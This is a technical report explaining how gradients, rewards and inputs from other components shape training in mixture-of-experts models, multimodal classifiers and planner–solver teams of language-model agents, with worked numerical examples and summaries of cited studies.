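# How system-level behaviour shapes the training of learned components in multi-agent and modular AI systems

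## Components, systems and the three routes of feedback

Many AI systems consist of several learned parts that work on one task. A large language model may contain dozens of parallel sub-networks, of which only a few process any given word. A question-answering system may combine a model that searches with one that writes, and a team of language-model agents may have one agent plan a job and another carry it out. Engineers mostly measure the final output of the whole system and use that measurement to adjust the parts. The training of each part therefore depends on what all the others do. If one part changes, the same mistake in the output can require the opposite correction in a neighbouring part.

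In this report, a *component* is a part of a system with its own trainable weights (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) or its own trained role. The *system objective* is the training loss or reward computed on the whole system's output. A component's *intended role* is the job its designers gave it, often through its name, its prompt or its place in the architecture. Its *learned role* is what it does in the system after training.

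In a mixture-of-experts language model, for example, the components are the experts, which are parallel sub-networks, and a router that sends each piece of text to a few of them. The system objective is the usual one for language models, to reduce the error in predicting the next word. Each expert's intended role is barely specified, since designers rarely assign it a subject.

A pipeline has more definite roles. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) describes a pipeline in which a searcher looks for material and a generator uses it to answer. In the main experiments, both roles share one set of weights, so the definition of a component has to include trained roles as well as separate sets of weights.

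The third system, from *ReMA* (Wan, Li and colleagues, 2025), is a team of two language-model agents trained together to solve mathematics problems. A planner writes guidance on how to approach the problem, and a solver reads the problem and the guidance and works out an answer. The system objective is the correctness of that answer.

The same experiments show how far a learned role can drift from the intended one. In one variant, the planner had to choose among three actions: break the problem into subproblems, rewrite it more simply, or leave the plan empty and let the solver attack the question directly. A planner with 8 billion parameters learned to vary its choice with the difficulty of the problem. A planner with 1 billion soon settled on the empty plan, passing the question along instead of planning. Wan and colleagues attribute this to the penalties for badly formatted output, which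 an empty plan avoids. That is plausible, but the small planner also worked with a small solver. If that solver was too weak to benefit from plans, this could also explain why the planner stopped writing them.

Agents can also develop roles that nobody intended. In *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (2026), seven agents played Cleanup, a game in which apples grow only if somebody keeps a river clean. Each agent had its own small set of added weights and no role label. After training, three agents ate 57 to 60 apples each, three cleaned and ate none, and one barely moved. When all seven shared one set of added weights, this division of labour disappeared. In a cooking game from the same paper, two agents reached a high reward even though one did most of the loading and the other waited about 72% of the time, so a high system score is poor evidence of what each component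 does.

The rest of a system can affect a component's training by three routes. Derivatives can pass back to the component through the other components, a reward for the system's output can scale the component's updates, and the other components can produce the inputs on which it trains. A mixture-of-experts model relies on derivatives and inputs, while a team of agents that exchange text relies on rewards and inputs.

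### Derivatives and the chain rule

Gradient descent starts from a loss, a number that gets smaller as the output gets better. For each weight it computes the gradient, meaning the change in the loss per small increase in that weight, and then takes a step the other way:

new weight = old weight − step size × gradient

Training raises a weight when its gradient is negative and lowers it when its gradient is positive. Most weights affect the loss only through later computations, so their gradients are calculated with the chain rule, which multiplies the slopes of the successive steps from the weight to the loss.

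The smallest system that shows the consequence has two components, each of which multiplies its input by one number. The first turns x into w₁·x, and the second turns that into the output, w₂·w₁·x. Let the loss be half the squared difference between output and target. By the chain rule, the gradient on the first component is

gradient on w₁ = (output − target) · w₂ · x

Now fix x = 1, the target at 1 and w₁ = 0.5, and vary only the second component.

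| w₂ | Output | Output − target | Gradient on w₁ | w₁ after a step of size 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| −1 | −0.5 | −1.5 | +1.5 | 0.35 |

The first component, its input and the target are the same in all three rows, but training raises w₁, leaves it unchanged or lowers it depending on the neighbouring component. Each outcome is correct for the system. In the last row, for example, lowering w₁ to 0.35 moves the output from −0.5 to −0.35, which is closer to the target.

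The second component enters the formula twice, through the error and as a multiplier. If w₂ = 0, the output is 0, which is wrong, but the gradient on w₁ is also zero because the error is multiplied by w₂. A component may therefore stop changing either because it works well or because another component blocks its training signal.

In practice, training changes both weights at once, so the best value of w₁ also keeps changing as w₂ does. The loss doesn't determine how the components divide the work either, because it is zero for any pair with w₁·w₂ = 1, such as 2 and 0.5 or −1 and −1. If the designers had intended the first component to double its input, the system objective would not enforce that.

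### Rewards for components that exchange text

Backpropagation applies the chain rule through a whole network. Schulman, Heess and colleagues (2015) explain in *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* that it suffices only when the loss is a deterministic, differentiable function of the weights. A planner that writes text does not meet this condition, because its network computes a probability for every possible next word and then draws one at random. A slight change in a weight shifts the probabilities slightly, but the solver receives either the same word or a different one, so backpropagation cannot pass a gradient through that word to the planner.

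The probability of a given plan does still vary smoothly with the weights, and the policy gradient makes use of that:

∇J = E[ R · ∇ log π(a | s) ]

Here J is the expected reward, and π(a | s) is the probability that the component, called a policy in this setting, gives to action a in situation s. R is the reward that followed, and E is the average over sampled attempts. The term ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction to move the weights to make the action more likely. The update therefore makes each action the component tried more likely in proportion to the reward that followed.

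Expected reward is the sum, over all actions, of each action's probability times its reward. Only the probabilities depend on the weights, and the slope of a probability equals the probability times the slope of its logarithm. The slope of expected reward is therefore the average of reward times the slope of the log-probability, which sampling can estimate.

The method needs only the value of the reward, not its derivative, so a bare "right" or "wrong" is enough. However, Schulman and colleagues note that this gradient estimate usually has higher variance than one that passes a derivative straight through, and that the variance often grows in proportion to the number of sampled quantities. They also prove that when a system uses both kinds of feedback, the gradient is the sum of two terms. The first covers the smooth paths from a weight to the loss. The second covers each sampled output that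 the weight influences directly, and multiplies the slope of that output's log-probability by the sum of all the costs downstream of it.

In Wan and colleagues' team, the probability of a whole attempt is the planner's probability of writing the plan times the solver's probability of giving the answer, given the problem and the plan. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, and if the two agents have separate weights, each weight appears in only one term. The planner's gradient is then the average of R · ∇ log π(plan | problem). This gradient contains no derivative of the solver, but it depends on the solver's behaviour through R.

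Changing one component can reverse the direction of another's training. Suppose a planner chooses between plans A and B, and the solver gets the right answer 80% of the time under A and 20% under B. If p is the probability of choosing A, the expected reward is 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p). Its slope is 0.6, so training raises p. If a different solver succeeds 30% of the time under A and 60% under B, the slope becomes −0.3, and training makes the planner choose B more often. The first multiplier's training reversed in the same way when its neighbour changed sign.

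Raw rewards are a noisy guide, though. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, every success makes its own plan more likely, lucky or not, while failures change nothing. The standard remedy subtracts a *baseline* b, which may depend on the situation but not on the action drawn:

∇J = E[ (R − b) · ∇ log π(a | s) ]

With b = 0.5, a failure now makes its plan less likely. Subtracting b also reduces the variance of the gradient estimate. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows that the expected gradient stays the same, because b is the same for every plan and the plans' probabilities always sum to one, so the subtracted term averages to zero.

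The best-known choice of baseline is the reward one would expect anyway, and subtracting it gives the *advantage*:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q is the expected reward after taking action a in situation s, and V is the expected reward in that situation averaged over the actions the component might take. A positive advantage means the action turned out better than the component's average. A second network, the critic, often learns to predict V.

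In a team, whether a component's output is better than expected depends partly on its teammates. When the solver improves, V rises for the planner, and a plan that used to beat expectations becomes ordinary. *JoMoHa* (Wu, Lan and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this in its critics. It pairs a Solver, which performs tasks, with an Engineer, which writes the Solver's *harness*, the program that organises how the model is used during a task. Each role has its own critic, which receives a short summary of the conditions of the collaboration, including the training version, because how well a harness works depends on the Solver that runs under it.

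Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, does without the critic. Shao and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced it for mathematical reasoning. It samples n answers to the same prompt, scores them, and uses the group itself as the yardstick:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, rₙ)) / std(r₁, …, rₙ)

If one answer in four is right, the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0, with mean 0.25 and standard deviation 0.43. The right answer gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes no reward signal. The full method also limits how far one batch can move the policy, and usually penalises drift from a reference model.

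Lambert points out that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to prompts on which nearly all answers get the same score. A single success among eight answers gets a normalized score of about 2.65, while a success in a group that is half right gets 1. Some variants therefore only subtract the mean, but this gives less weight to rare successes on very hard problems, which may be just what the model should learn from.

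Most of the multi-agent papers that Zhang (2026) surveys in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* use GRPO by default. When GRPO is used to train a planner, it compares plans. For example, *A Goal Without a Plan Is Just a Wish* (2025) samples a group of plans for each task and bases part of their score on executor agents with frozen weights, so only the planner changes. The resulting planner fits those executors but may not suit others.

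GRPO is also imprecise, because it gives every token in an answer the same advantage. In long tasks, as Zhang observes in a companion survey, *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), choosing the right tool therefore gets no more credit than a trivial formatting step. The same problem arises among the members of a team. A sound plan receives the same zero reward as a useless one if the solver makes an arithmetic error. Working out what each member contributed is called credit assignment.

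### Inputs from the other components

A component can also change because its inputs change, even if its reward and update rule stay the same. The solver's policy gradient is averaged over the plans that the planner writes. If the planner always splits problems into small steps, the solver trains on small steps and never on whole problems. Likewise, an expert in a mixture-of-experts model trains only on the text the router sends it.

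Some systems use this route by design. *Mixture-of-Minds* (2025), a system for answering questions about tables, trains its planning agent first, then its coding agent, whose inputs include the trained planner's plans, and finally its answering agent, whose inputs include both plans and code. In *SAGE* (2026), a critic scores every plan between 0 and 1, and the solver receives the plan only if the score is at least 0.3. Otherwise, it answers without a plan. The threshold and the critic's scoring together determine the mix of questions with and without plans on which the solver trains.

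Wu and colleagues measured what may happen when this feedback goes badly. They train two agents with a single task reward, each on the text it generated, and no derivative passes through the harness. But the harness shapes every step the Solver takes, and therefore its training data. When they updated the two agents in alternating phases on ALFWorld, a benchmark of household tasks in text form, performance rose and then collapsed. To find out why, they tested two successive versions of the Solver, both with and without the same saved harness. The harness lowered the earlier Solver's success rate by 4 points and the later one's by 17, although the harness's code had not changed. In one episode, the later Solver could clean a sponge and put it on a cart in 14 turns without the harness. With it, the Solver reached the 50-turn limit because the harness failed to register that the sponge was clean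 and kept sending the Solver back to clean it.

Most of the damage was in the Solver's own weights, since success with no learned harness fell from 82.5% for the earlier Solver to 48.0% for the later one. Wu and colleagues suspect that training under mismatched harnesses caused this drop. Their test cannot prove it, because reinforcement learning sometimes degrades a model even without mismatched harnesses. But a Solver trained with no learned harness reached 89.5% on the same benchmark, which makes the mismatched harnesses the more likely cause.

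## Gradients passed back through other modules

The two multipliers in the earlier example worked in series, so the second could scale or reverse the first one's gradient. When components work side by side and the system adds their results, each affects the other's training through the error. A typical case is a video classifier with one encoder (a network that turns raw data into features) for sound and another for images. Researchers call each type of input a *modality*, and each encoder together with its part of the final layer a *branch*. Combining the branches only near the output is called *late fusion*.

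### The error that remains

Suppose that the classifier answers a yes-or-no question. The audio branch produces a score a, the visual branch a score b, and a sigmoid function turns their sum into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b))

The label y is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The usual loss is −log p when y = 1 and −log(1 − p) when y = 0. The slope of p with respect to the sum is p(1 − p), so the slope of the loss is p − 1 in the first case and p in the second, which is p − y in both. Raising either score by one unit raises the sum by one unit, so the two branches receive the same gradient:

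∂L/∂a = ∂L/∂b = p − y

The chain rule then multiplies this number by the slope of each score with respect to the branch's own weights. The formula does not include the prediction that the visual branch would make by itself. The table compares the gradient on b in the joint system with the gradient the same branch would get if it trained alone, with a label of 1 throughout.

| a | b | Gradient on b, joint | Gradient on b, alone |
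|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | −0.018 | −0.500 |
| 4 | −1 | −0.047 | −0.731 |
| −2 | 0 | −0.881 | −0.500 |

In the first row, the visual branch provides no information about the answer, but the audio branch has already brought p to 0.982. The visual branch would get a gradient about 28 times larger if it were trained alone. In the second row, the visual branch is wrong, and the audio branch compensates for the error.

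The third row shows a benefit of training the branches together. When the audio branch is wrong, the visual branch gets a larger gradient than it would alone, so training focuses it on the examples where it is needed. But a large network can fit nearly all its training examples, including kinds it would get wrong in new data. The audio branch may then leave the visual branch almost no error to correct during training, even though it makes many errors on new data.

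The result also holds for many classes and for the most common form of late fusion, which concatenates the two sets of features and applies one linear layer. Peng, Wei and colleagues (2022) point out in *Balanced Multimodal Learning via On-the-fly Gradient Modulation* that this layer splits into two blocks whose outputs are added together. The gradient on each class score is again the predicted probability minus the label, and this shared term is almost the only link between the encoders during training.

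A small difference in learning speed can therefore have lasting effects. Suppose an audio branch and a visual branch each multiply one input feature by a weight that starts at zero, and the audio feature is three times as large as the visual one. Both features always indicate the correct answer. Each training step raises a branch's score in proportion to the shared error times the square of its feature, so the audio score stays nine times the visual one. When the two scores add up to 5, the audio branch supplies 4.5 and the error is below 0.01, so training nearly stops before the visual branch has learned much, even though its feature is just as reliable.

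### Competition between modalities

In real encoders, which are nonlinear, even a tiny head start can decide the outcome. *Modality Competition* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) proves this for a simplified model with two modalities and many classes. Each class has one characteristic pattern in each modality. An input contains the pattern of its true class, weaker traces of a few others, and noise. In a small fraction of examples (μ₁ for the first modality, μ₂ for the second), the true pattern is too faint for that modality alone to identify the class. Each modality has a single-layer encoder, and the network adds the two encoders' outputs.

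Training has two phases. At the start, every neuron has random weights, and in each encoder some neuron happens to match a given class's pattern slightly. Neurons respond very weakly to a poor match, so the match grows at a rate proportional to its square or a higher power. This magnifies small differences. If two matches start at 0.11 and 0.10 and each grows at a rate equal to its square, the first reaches 10 when the second is only at about 1. The first phase ends when one modality's neurons have learned the pattern and the other's remain near their starting values.

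In the first phase, both encoders still receive a substantial error signal, and the one with the better combination of starting weights and signal strength wins. In the second phase, the loss falls sharply and the winning modality keeps its lead, while the losing encoder stays near its initial level until training has almost converged. The leftover error therefore matters mainly in the second phase.

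This competition happens separately for each class, so images may win for some classes and sound for others. A stronger pattern improves a modality's chances, but Huang and colleagues prove that the weaker modality still has a non-negligible chance of winning even when the difference in strength is extreme.

They also prove that a network trained on one modality reaches zero training error and a test error of about μ₁ or μ₂. The joint network reaches zero training error too, but its test error is about

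p₁μ₁ + p₂μ₂

where p₁ and p₂ are the chances that each modality wins, and add up to nearly 1. Suppose the two modalities fail on 2% and 6% of examples and the first wins 70% of the time. The joint network then errs on about 3.2%, which is worse than the first modality alone. If the failures were independent, a network that used both well could in principle get close to 0.12%.

Huang and colleagues prove that the losing encoder's test error is at least 1/K for K classes, which is the error from failing on a single class. This is a weaker result than their comparison to random guessing suggests. The proofs also cover only one-layer encoders with late fusion and a very large number of classes.

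But experiments with deeper networks show a similar pattern. Li, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Multi-modal Model Performance with Adaptive Gradient Modulation*, trained classifiers on CREMA-D, a set of video clips of actors expressing six emotions. Vision was the more informative modality, and the visual network reached 75.9% accuracy alone, but the visual branch of the joint model reached only 22.7%. The joint model scored 61.1%, so adding sound made the system less accurate than vision alone. When they combined the inputs earlier in the network, the visual branch's accuracy fell to 16.9%.

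Sometimes no encoder in a jointly trained network learns well. *Fusion-Free Multimodal Classification with Heterogeneous Deep Ensembles* (2026) describes a network with three encoders trained on an artificial three-modality version of ImageNet, a large image collection. With nearly all the data in one modality, that modality's encoder reached 2.6% accuracy inside the joint network and 74.4% when trained separately. The paper's explanation is that the joint network reached zero training loss before any encoder had learned useful features.

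### A collapsed branch behind a good score

The CREMA-D failure is easy to spot because the joint model performs worse than one of its parts. In *Strong Fused Performance Can Mask Branch Collapse in a Dual-View Heart-Sound Classifier*, Khan, Islam and Iqbal (2026) found a failure that the overall score hides. They rebuilt AudioFuse, which labels heart recordings as normal or abnormal from two views of the same sound. A transformer reads the spectrogram, an image of the sound's frequencies over time, and a smaller convolutional network reads the raw waveform. A two-layer network combines their features.

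The joint model had a ROC-AUC of 0.9412 on held-out data from PhysioNet/CinC 2016, a public collection of 3,240 recordings. ROC-AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random abnormal recording above a random normal one, so chance is 0.5. The waveform branch trained alone scored 0.9409, so the spectrogram branch, which has 72% of the system's weights, seemed to add nothing.

Khan and colleagues diagnose collapse only if a branch meets three conditions. They first replaced the spectrogram with zeros, which changed the score by 0.00005. This means the system doesn't use the branch, but the branch might still have learned features that the final layers ignore.

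They therefore froze the branch and trained a linear classifier on its features, which scored 0.7995. The same branch with its initial random weights scored 0.7903. The difference is well within the noise, so the first score is little evidence that the branch had learned anything. When the branch was trained alone, it scored 0.9164 on this test.

The last condition is that the branch can learn its task under other circumstances. A separate spectrogram network of the same design scored 0.9303, while the branch in the joint model scored 0.4868 when used without the waveform. Khan and colleagues trained the separate network with different settings, but giving the joint model the same settings barely changed the gap.

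This last check is needed because a branch can also be useless if its input is uninformative or its design is unsuitable. On a second heart-sound collection, CirCor, the other two tests indicated collapse. But the separate spectrogram network beat a conventional baseline by only 0.048, short of the 0.05 the researchers had required in advance, so they did not diagnose collapse.

The collapse happened early. Over the first two passes through the data, the waveform branch's weights changed 8.3 times as much, relative to their size, as the spectrogram branch's. The spectrogram branch never scored above 0.696 on its own in any of ten runs, which rules out the possibility that it learned its task and later lost the ability. This fits the two-phase account, although Khan and colleagues do not claim to have proved the cause.

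To restore the spectrogram branch, they started both branches from weights trained separately on the same recordings. The original recipe also froze the branches for a while and lowered their learning rate, so they tested all eight combinations of these three changes. Using separately trained weights alone raised the spectrogram branch's score from 0.50 to 0.90, and the full recipe raised it to 0.93. With random starting weights, lowering the learning rate raised the score to 0.67, and freezing the branches didn't help.

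Which branch lost depended partly on how well each input predicted the label, not just on the architecture. The researchers planted an artificial clue to the label in the spectrogram. The waveform branch still dominated when the clue alone scored 0.825, but the spectrogram branch dominated in all three runs when the clue scored 0.966 or more.

### Remedies and their costs

Gradient rescaling slows the leading branch. Peng and colleagues compare the probabilities that the branches, taken separately, give to the correct label. If their ratio ρ is above 1 for a branch, they multiply its encoder's gradient by

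k = 1 − tanh(α · ρ)

where α sets the strength. In the example with a = 4 and b = 0, the separate probabilities are 0.982 and 0.5, so ρ is 1.96. With α = 0.5, the audio encoder's gradient shrinks to about a quarter, but the visual branch's is still −0.018. The method can therefore help only indirectly, by keeping the audio branch from removing the error too soon. Smaller gradients also carry less random noise, which may help a network do well on new data, so Peng and colleagues add noise back.

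Rescaling needs few extra components but a lot of tuning. *On Uni-Modal Feature Learning in Supervised Multi-Modal Learning* (Du, Teng and colleagues, 2023) lists the settings to choose again for each dataset, including the strength of the intervention, when it starts and ends, and the use of noise. *Rethinking Gradient Modulation in Multimodal Regression* (2026) adds that the best strength changes during training. *Probe-Guided Gradient Balancing for Multimodal Learning* (2026) observes that most methods judge the branches by signals from the joint model, and that the dominant branch has already distorted those signals.

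An adaptive version by Li and colleagues raised accuracy on CREMA-D from 61.1% to 78.5%, but in the heart-sound system, Peng and colleagues' method lifted the spectrogram branch only from 0.55 to 0.61. *On-the-fly Modulation for Balanced Multimodal Learning* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2024) proposes randomly dropping the leading branch's features instead. Whenever *a* is dropped from the sum, the visual branch in the example receives its full gradient of −0.5. A simpler form of dropout, which removed either view at random, only partly restored the spectrogram branch.

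A more direct remedy gives each branch its own loss in addition to the joint one. With weight λ on the visual branch's loss, its gradient becomes

(p − y) + λ(p_b − y)

where p_b is the probability from b alone. With λ = 1, the example gives −0.518 instead of −0.018. The price is an additional output layer for each branch and a choice of weights, and the losses may pull an encoder in different directions. In Du and colleagues' experiments, equal weights made almost no difference on the sound-and-video collection VGG-Sound (49.9% against 49.5%) and lowered accuracy on the video collection Kinetics-400 from 74.3% to 73.2%. Gradient-Blending, which calculates the weights from how much each branch overfits, did better on both but needs an extra split of the data and repeated training.

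*BalanceBenchmark* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 remedies on seven datasets, and nearly all beat plain joint training. On CREMA-D, methods that change the loss averaged 71.5%, methods that change the optimisation averaged 70.3%, and the baseline scored 65.5%. The loss methods also needed about half as much computation as the optimisation methods. However, some of the optimisation methods retrain or alternate between branches, so the group's average probably overstates how much computation simple rescaling needs.

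Separate pretraining entirely removes the competition between branches, but it requires a training run for each one. The simplest version never trains the branches together and averages their predictions. On UCF101, a dataset of human action videos, Du and colleagues scored 86.8% this way and 82.3% with a joint model.

Averaging loses any pattern that exists only in the combination of inputs. Suppose the answer is yes when a voice and a face match and no when they differ. Neither input alone carries any information about the answer, so separately trained branches cannot learn to predict it. Du and colleagues call such patterns *paired features*. On some VGG-Sound classes, their joint model's accuracy was higher than the sum of the two separate models' accuracies.

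Du and colleagues choose between the two approaches with a test that takes little compute. They freeze the separately trained encoders, train a linear classifier on both sets of features, and compare its accuracy with that of averaging the separately trained models' predictions. Averaging won on UCF101. The classifier won on VGG-Sound, by 51.0% to 46.1%, so there they trained the branches jointly and penalised each encoder for straying from the features of its separately trained counterpart. This reached 53.5%.

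When each modality is introduced also matters. *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (2022) argues that networks which receive their second modality late fail to learn combined information, and recommends training on all modalities from the start. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) similarly reports that the longer a large model trained on text alone before it saw images, the less active its visual layers became and the less it attended to the images. Pretraining only one branch may therefore give it a head start, which pretraining both is meant to prevent.

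### When a weak branch does no harm

Balancing the branches of a model can lower its accuracy. *PDMP* (Wei, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports accuracies on AVE, a collection of videos of everyday events, of 62.2% for sound alone, 31.4% for images alone and 66.2% for the joint model. Sound already dominated, which was appropriate given its higher accuracy. Three methods that rescale gradients to balance the branches lowered the joint model's accuracy to between 63.6% and 65.6%.

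Wei and colleagues conclude that the branch with the best separate performance should lead. Their method multiplies that branch's gradient, by 15 on AVE, where it reached 71.3%. But sound was also the faster learner on AVE, so the method sped up both encoders equally. Simply raising the learning rate 15-fold gave 69.2%, well over half the gain. Several methods with separate losses or alternating training also beat the joint model on AVE, which suggests that the harm came from holding back the good branch rather than from helping the poor one. On CREMA-D, Xu and colleagues found that reducing a large imbalance helped up to a point, but further balancing lowered accuracy, sometimes below the baseline.

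The weak branch barely reduced the heart-sound classifier's accuracy. Both views came from the same recording, and the waveform was sufficient. Restoring the spectrogram branch gave no significant gain over averaging two separately trained networks, although a fault in the training schedule had lowered the restored model's performance in that comparison. On CirCor, the joint score was slightly lower with the branch restored, at 0.768 instead of 0.778.

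A weak branch therefore does not reduce accuracy if the strong branch already captures what the weak one could add, and if the strong branch's input remains available and clean. *The Illusion of Balanced Multimodal Sentiment Analysis* (2026) warns that a model which leans on one modality becomes sensitive to noise or gaps in it. The heart-sound classifier performed no better than chance without the waveform, so the spectrogram could not have served as a backup for a faulty waveform.

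## Routers and experts in mixture-of-experts models

In the classifiers above, the audio and visual branches processed every example together, and each trained on the error the other left. A mixture of experts adds a router, which decides how much each expert contributes for each input, so the data can be divided among the experts. What they learn depends on how the loss treats their combined output and on which inputs the router sends them.

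### Cooperative and competitive errors

Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues (1991), in *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*, trained several small networks on the same inputs, together with a gating network that gives expert i a weight pᵢ. The weights are positive and add up to 1. If d is the target and oᵢ the output of expert i, the obvious error compares the target with the weighted blend:

E_blended = (d − Σ pᵢoᵢ)²

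Jacobs and colleagues proposed scoring each expert against the whole target instead, and averaging the scores:

E_separate = Σ pᵢ(d − oᵢ)²

The gradient of the blended error with respect to expert i's output is −2pᵢ(d − Σ pⱼoⱼ), and the gradient of the separate error is −2pᵢ(d − oᵢ). Suppose the target d is 1, both weights pᵢ are 0.5, and the experts' outputs oᵢ are 1.5 and 0.1.

| | Output | Gradient, blended error | Gradient, separate error |
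|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 1.5 | −0.2 | +0.5 |
| Second expert | 0.1 | −0.2 | −0.9 |

The blend is 0.8, which is below the target, so the blended error pushes both outputs up. With a step size of 0.1, it moves the first expert from 1.5 to 1.52, further from the target, whereas the separate error moves it down to 1.45. Hinton uses a picture of this situation in *Lecture 15* of an introductory neural networks course to argue against averaging the experts' outputs during training.

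Under the blended error, the first expert's correction also depends on the second expert. If the second had produced 0.9, the blend would have been 1.2 and the first expert's gradient +0.2, so training would have lowered the first expert's output. Under the separate error, another expert can change the size of the first expert's gradient by affecting how much weight the first expert gets, but it can never change the gradient's sign.

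The gating network learns from the same error. Under the separate error, it gives more weight to any expert whose squared error on an input is below the weighted average. In the example, the squared errors are 0.25 and 0.81 and the weighted average is 0.53, so the first expert gains weight. The added weight increases that expert's future gradients on similar inputs, and the system tends to end up with one expert per case.

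The separate error has a weakness early in training. When all the weights are equal, the expert furthest from the target gets the largest correction, which works against specialization. In their experiments, Jacobs and colleagues therefore used a third error:

E = −log Σ pᵢ exp(−½(d − oᵢ)²)

The third error multiplies each expert's correction by a factor that grows with that expert's accuracy relative to the others. If two equally weighted experts are 2 and 3 units from the target, their gradients have sizes 2 and 3 under the separate error but 1.85 and 0.23 under the third, so the better expert learns faster under the third.

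They tested this on recordings of four vowels by 75 speakers. The vowels form two pairs that are easy to confuse, and each expert could draw only a straight boundary. At first, all the experts moved towards the same compromise boundary. Then small differences between them grew, and some experts specialised in one pair of vowels and some in the other. The mixtures were as accurate as ordinary networks with one hidden layer and needed about half as many passes through the data. But in every run, with four or eight experts, all but two or three experts ended up with a weight of practically zero, which did no harm here because two or three boundaries were enough.

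Cooperation is the better choice when one component is supposed to correct another. In *Nested Mixture of Experts*, Ahn and Sentis (2020) use both kinds of error in one model of a robot's movements, choosing the error at each level to suit the components' intended roles. At the upper level, experts compete, and each covers one way the robot can touch its surroundings. Within each expert, physics equations and a neural network cooperate, so the network learns the effects that the equations miss.

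### Inside a modern layer

In a large language model, a mixture-of-experts layer processes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. The token arrives as a hidden state x, a vector that encodes the token and its context. The router has one vector rᵢ for each of the N experts, and the layer then does the following:

1. It computes a score for each expert, zᵢ = rᵢ · x.
2. It selects the k experts with the highest scores.
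3. It turns the selected scores into weights with a softmax, pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zⱼ), where the sum covers only the selected experts.
4. It runs those experts and adds up their outputs, y = Σ pᵢEᵢ(x).

If the router gives four experts scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1 and k = 2, the first two experts get weights of 0.73 and 0.27, and the other two do not run. Because only k experts run for each token, designers can add experts without increasing the computation per token.

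The loss depends on the sum y, so the selected experts cooperate in the sense of Jacobs and colleagues' first error. If g is the gradient of the loss on y, each selected expert's output receives the gradient pᵢg. The gradient on its score is

pᵢ · g · (Eᵢ(x) − y)

The derivative of the loss with respect to an expert's score is negative if shifting the layer's output towards that expert's output would reduce the loss, so training raises the score. The gradient for the router's vector rᵢ is this derivative times the input x.

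*Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts* (Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva, 2026) explains that an expert outside the top k gets no gradient from a token, and neither does its router vector. The loss therefore doesn't show how well an unselected expert would have handled the token. Similarly, if a router picks one of several whole agents and only the chosen agent earns a reward, the reward doesn't show how well the others would have done.

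Some models compute the softmax over all experts before selecting any. An unselected expert's score then still gets a gradient, because it appears in the denominator of the selected experts' routing weights, but the unselected expert's own parameters get none. Models that select only one expert (k = 1) need this or a similar method, because a softmax over a single score always equals 1 and the router would get no gradient from the prediction loss.

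### Why routing collapses

Suppose two experts start out equally good and the router happens to send slightly more tokens to the first. The first expert gets more training and improves, so the router raises its score and sends it even more tokens. The second gets less training and falls behind. If this continues, a few experts process nearly all the tokens, which researchers call *routing collapse*.

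Kiselev (2026), in *A Minimal Bifurcation Model of Load Imbalance in a Softmax Mixture-of-Experts Router*, reduces this loop to a single equation. Each selection raises the chosen expert's score in proportion to a number a, while both scores decay at a rate γ. If D is the difference between the scores, then on average

dD/dt = a · tanh(D / 2T) − γD

The tanh term is the difference between the two experts' shares of the inputs. T is the softmax temperature, and lowering it makes the router respond more strongly to small differences in score.

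An equal split is an equilibrium of this system, but it is stable only up to a = 2γT. When γ = T = 1, the threshold is 2. If a is 1.9, any imbalance dies out. If a is 2.2, even the smallest initial advantage grows until one expert handles about 75% of the inputs, and if a is 3, about 93%. For N experts, the threshold is NγT.

Above the threshold, the imbalance is also hard to correct. With a = 3, the leading expert keeps its lead until a constant push towards the other expert exceeds about 0.42. The roles then switch abruptly, and removing the push does not switch them back.

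The model leaves out the inputs and assumes that every selection raises an expert's score, whether or not the expert did well. Kiselev therefore also trained a small mixture on an artificial task that required fitting two different straight lines, using two experts that could each learn one. When he gave the router a constant bias towards one expert, that expert soon handled everything and the error rose. A weak balancing penalty barely helped, but a stronger one reduced the imbalance and the error.

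Once an expert has a low probability, the softmax itself slows its recovery. Xu, Deng and Zeng (2026), in *Softmax Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, analyse routers that run every expert and weight the outputs. If p is the probability of a suppressed expert that has become the better of two, it grows at the rate

dp/dt = 2p²(1 − p)² · Δ

where Δ measures its advantage over the other expert. One factor of p(1 − p) appears because a small weight gives the score only a small gradient. The other appears because a change in the score then barely moves a small probability. With a constant advantage, an expert that starts at 0.1% takes about 12 times as long to reach 5% as one that starts at 1%.

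With more than two experts, recovery can be much faster. If the experts with the most weight also increase the loss most, they lose probability quickly, and some of it goes to the suppressed expert. The recovery time may then grow only with the logarithm of 1/p.

Collapse can also be temporary. Xu and colleagues prove that in a simplified model with one shared target, where the experts' outputs can change freely, every expert keeps a positive routing probability in the long run as long as the experts learn at all. But that probability may be tiny, and if the experts learn slowly, the router can stay concentrated for a long time before it recovers. Recovery may be harder still in a layer with top-k selection, because an expert gets no training from tokens that aren't routed to it.

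They also tested recovery in a six-layer transformer with eight experts per layer. They suppressed one expert, identified the class of news text for which the router favoured that expert most, and removed the difference between the expert's router gradient and a rival's on that class. With runs cut off at 1,024 steps, the average recovery time of 796 steps rose by 44. When they also limited how many tokens each expert could take, it rose by 59 from about 810. These gradients therefore help an expert recover, but an increase of 6–7% suggests that they account for only a small part of the recovery.

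### Load balancing

The usual protection against collapse is an additional loss:

L_balance = N · Σ fᵢPᵢ

Here fᵢ is the fraction of selections in a batch that went to expert i, and Pᵢ is the average probability the router gave that expert, calculated with a softmax over all experts. With four experts and an even split, the loss is 1. If one expert gets half of the selections, the others get a sixth each, and the probabilities match these fractions, the loss is 1.33. Training minimises the prediction loss plus a small multiple of this loss.

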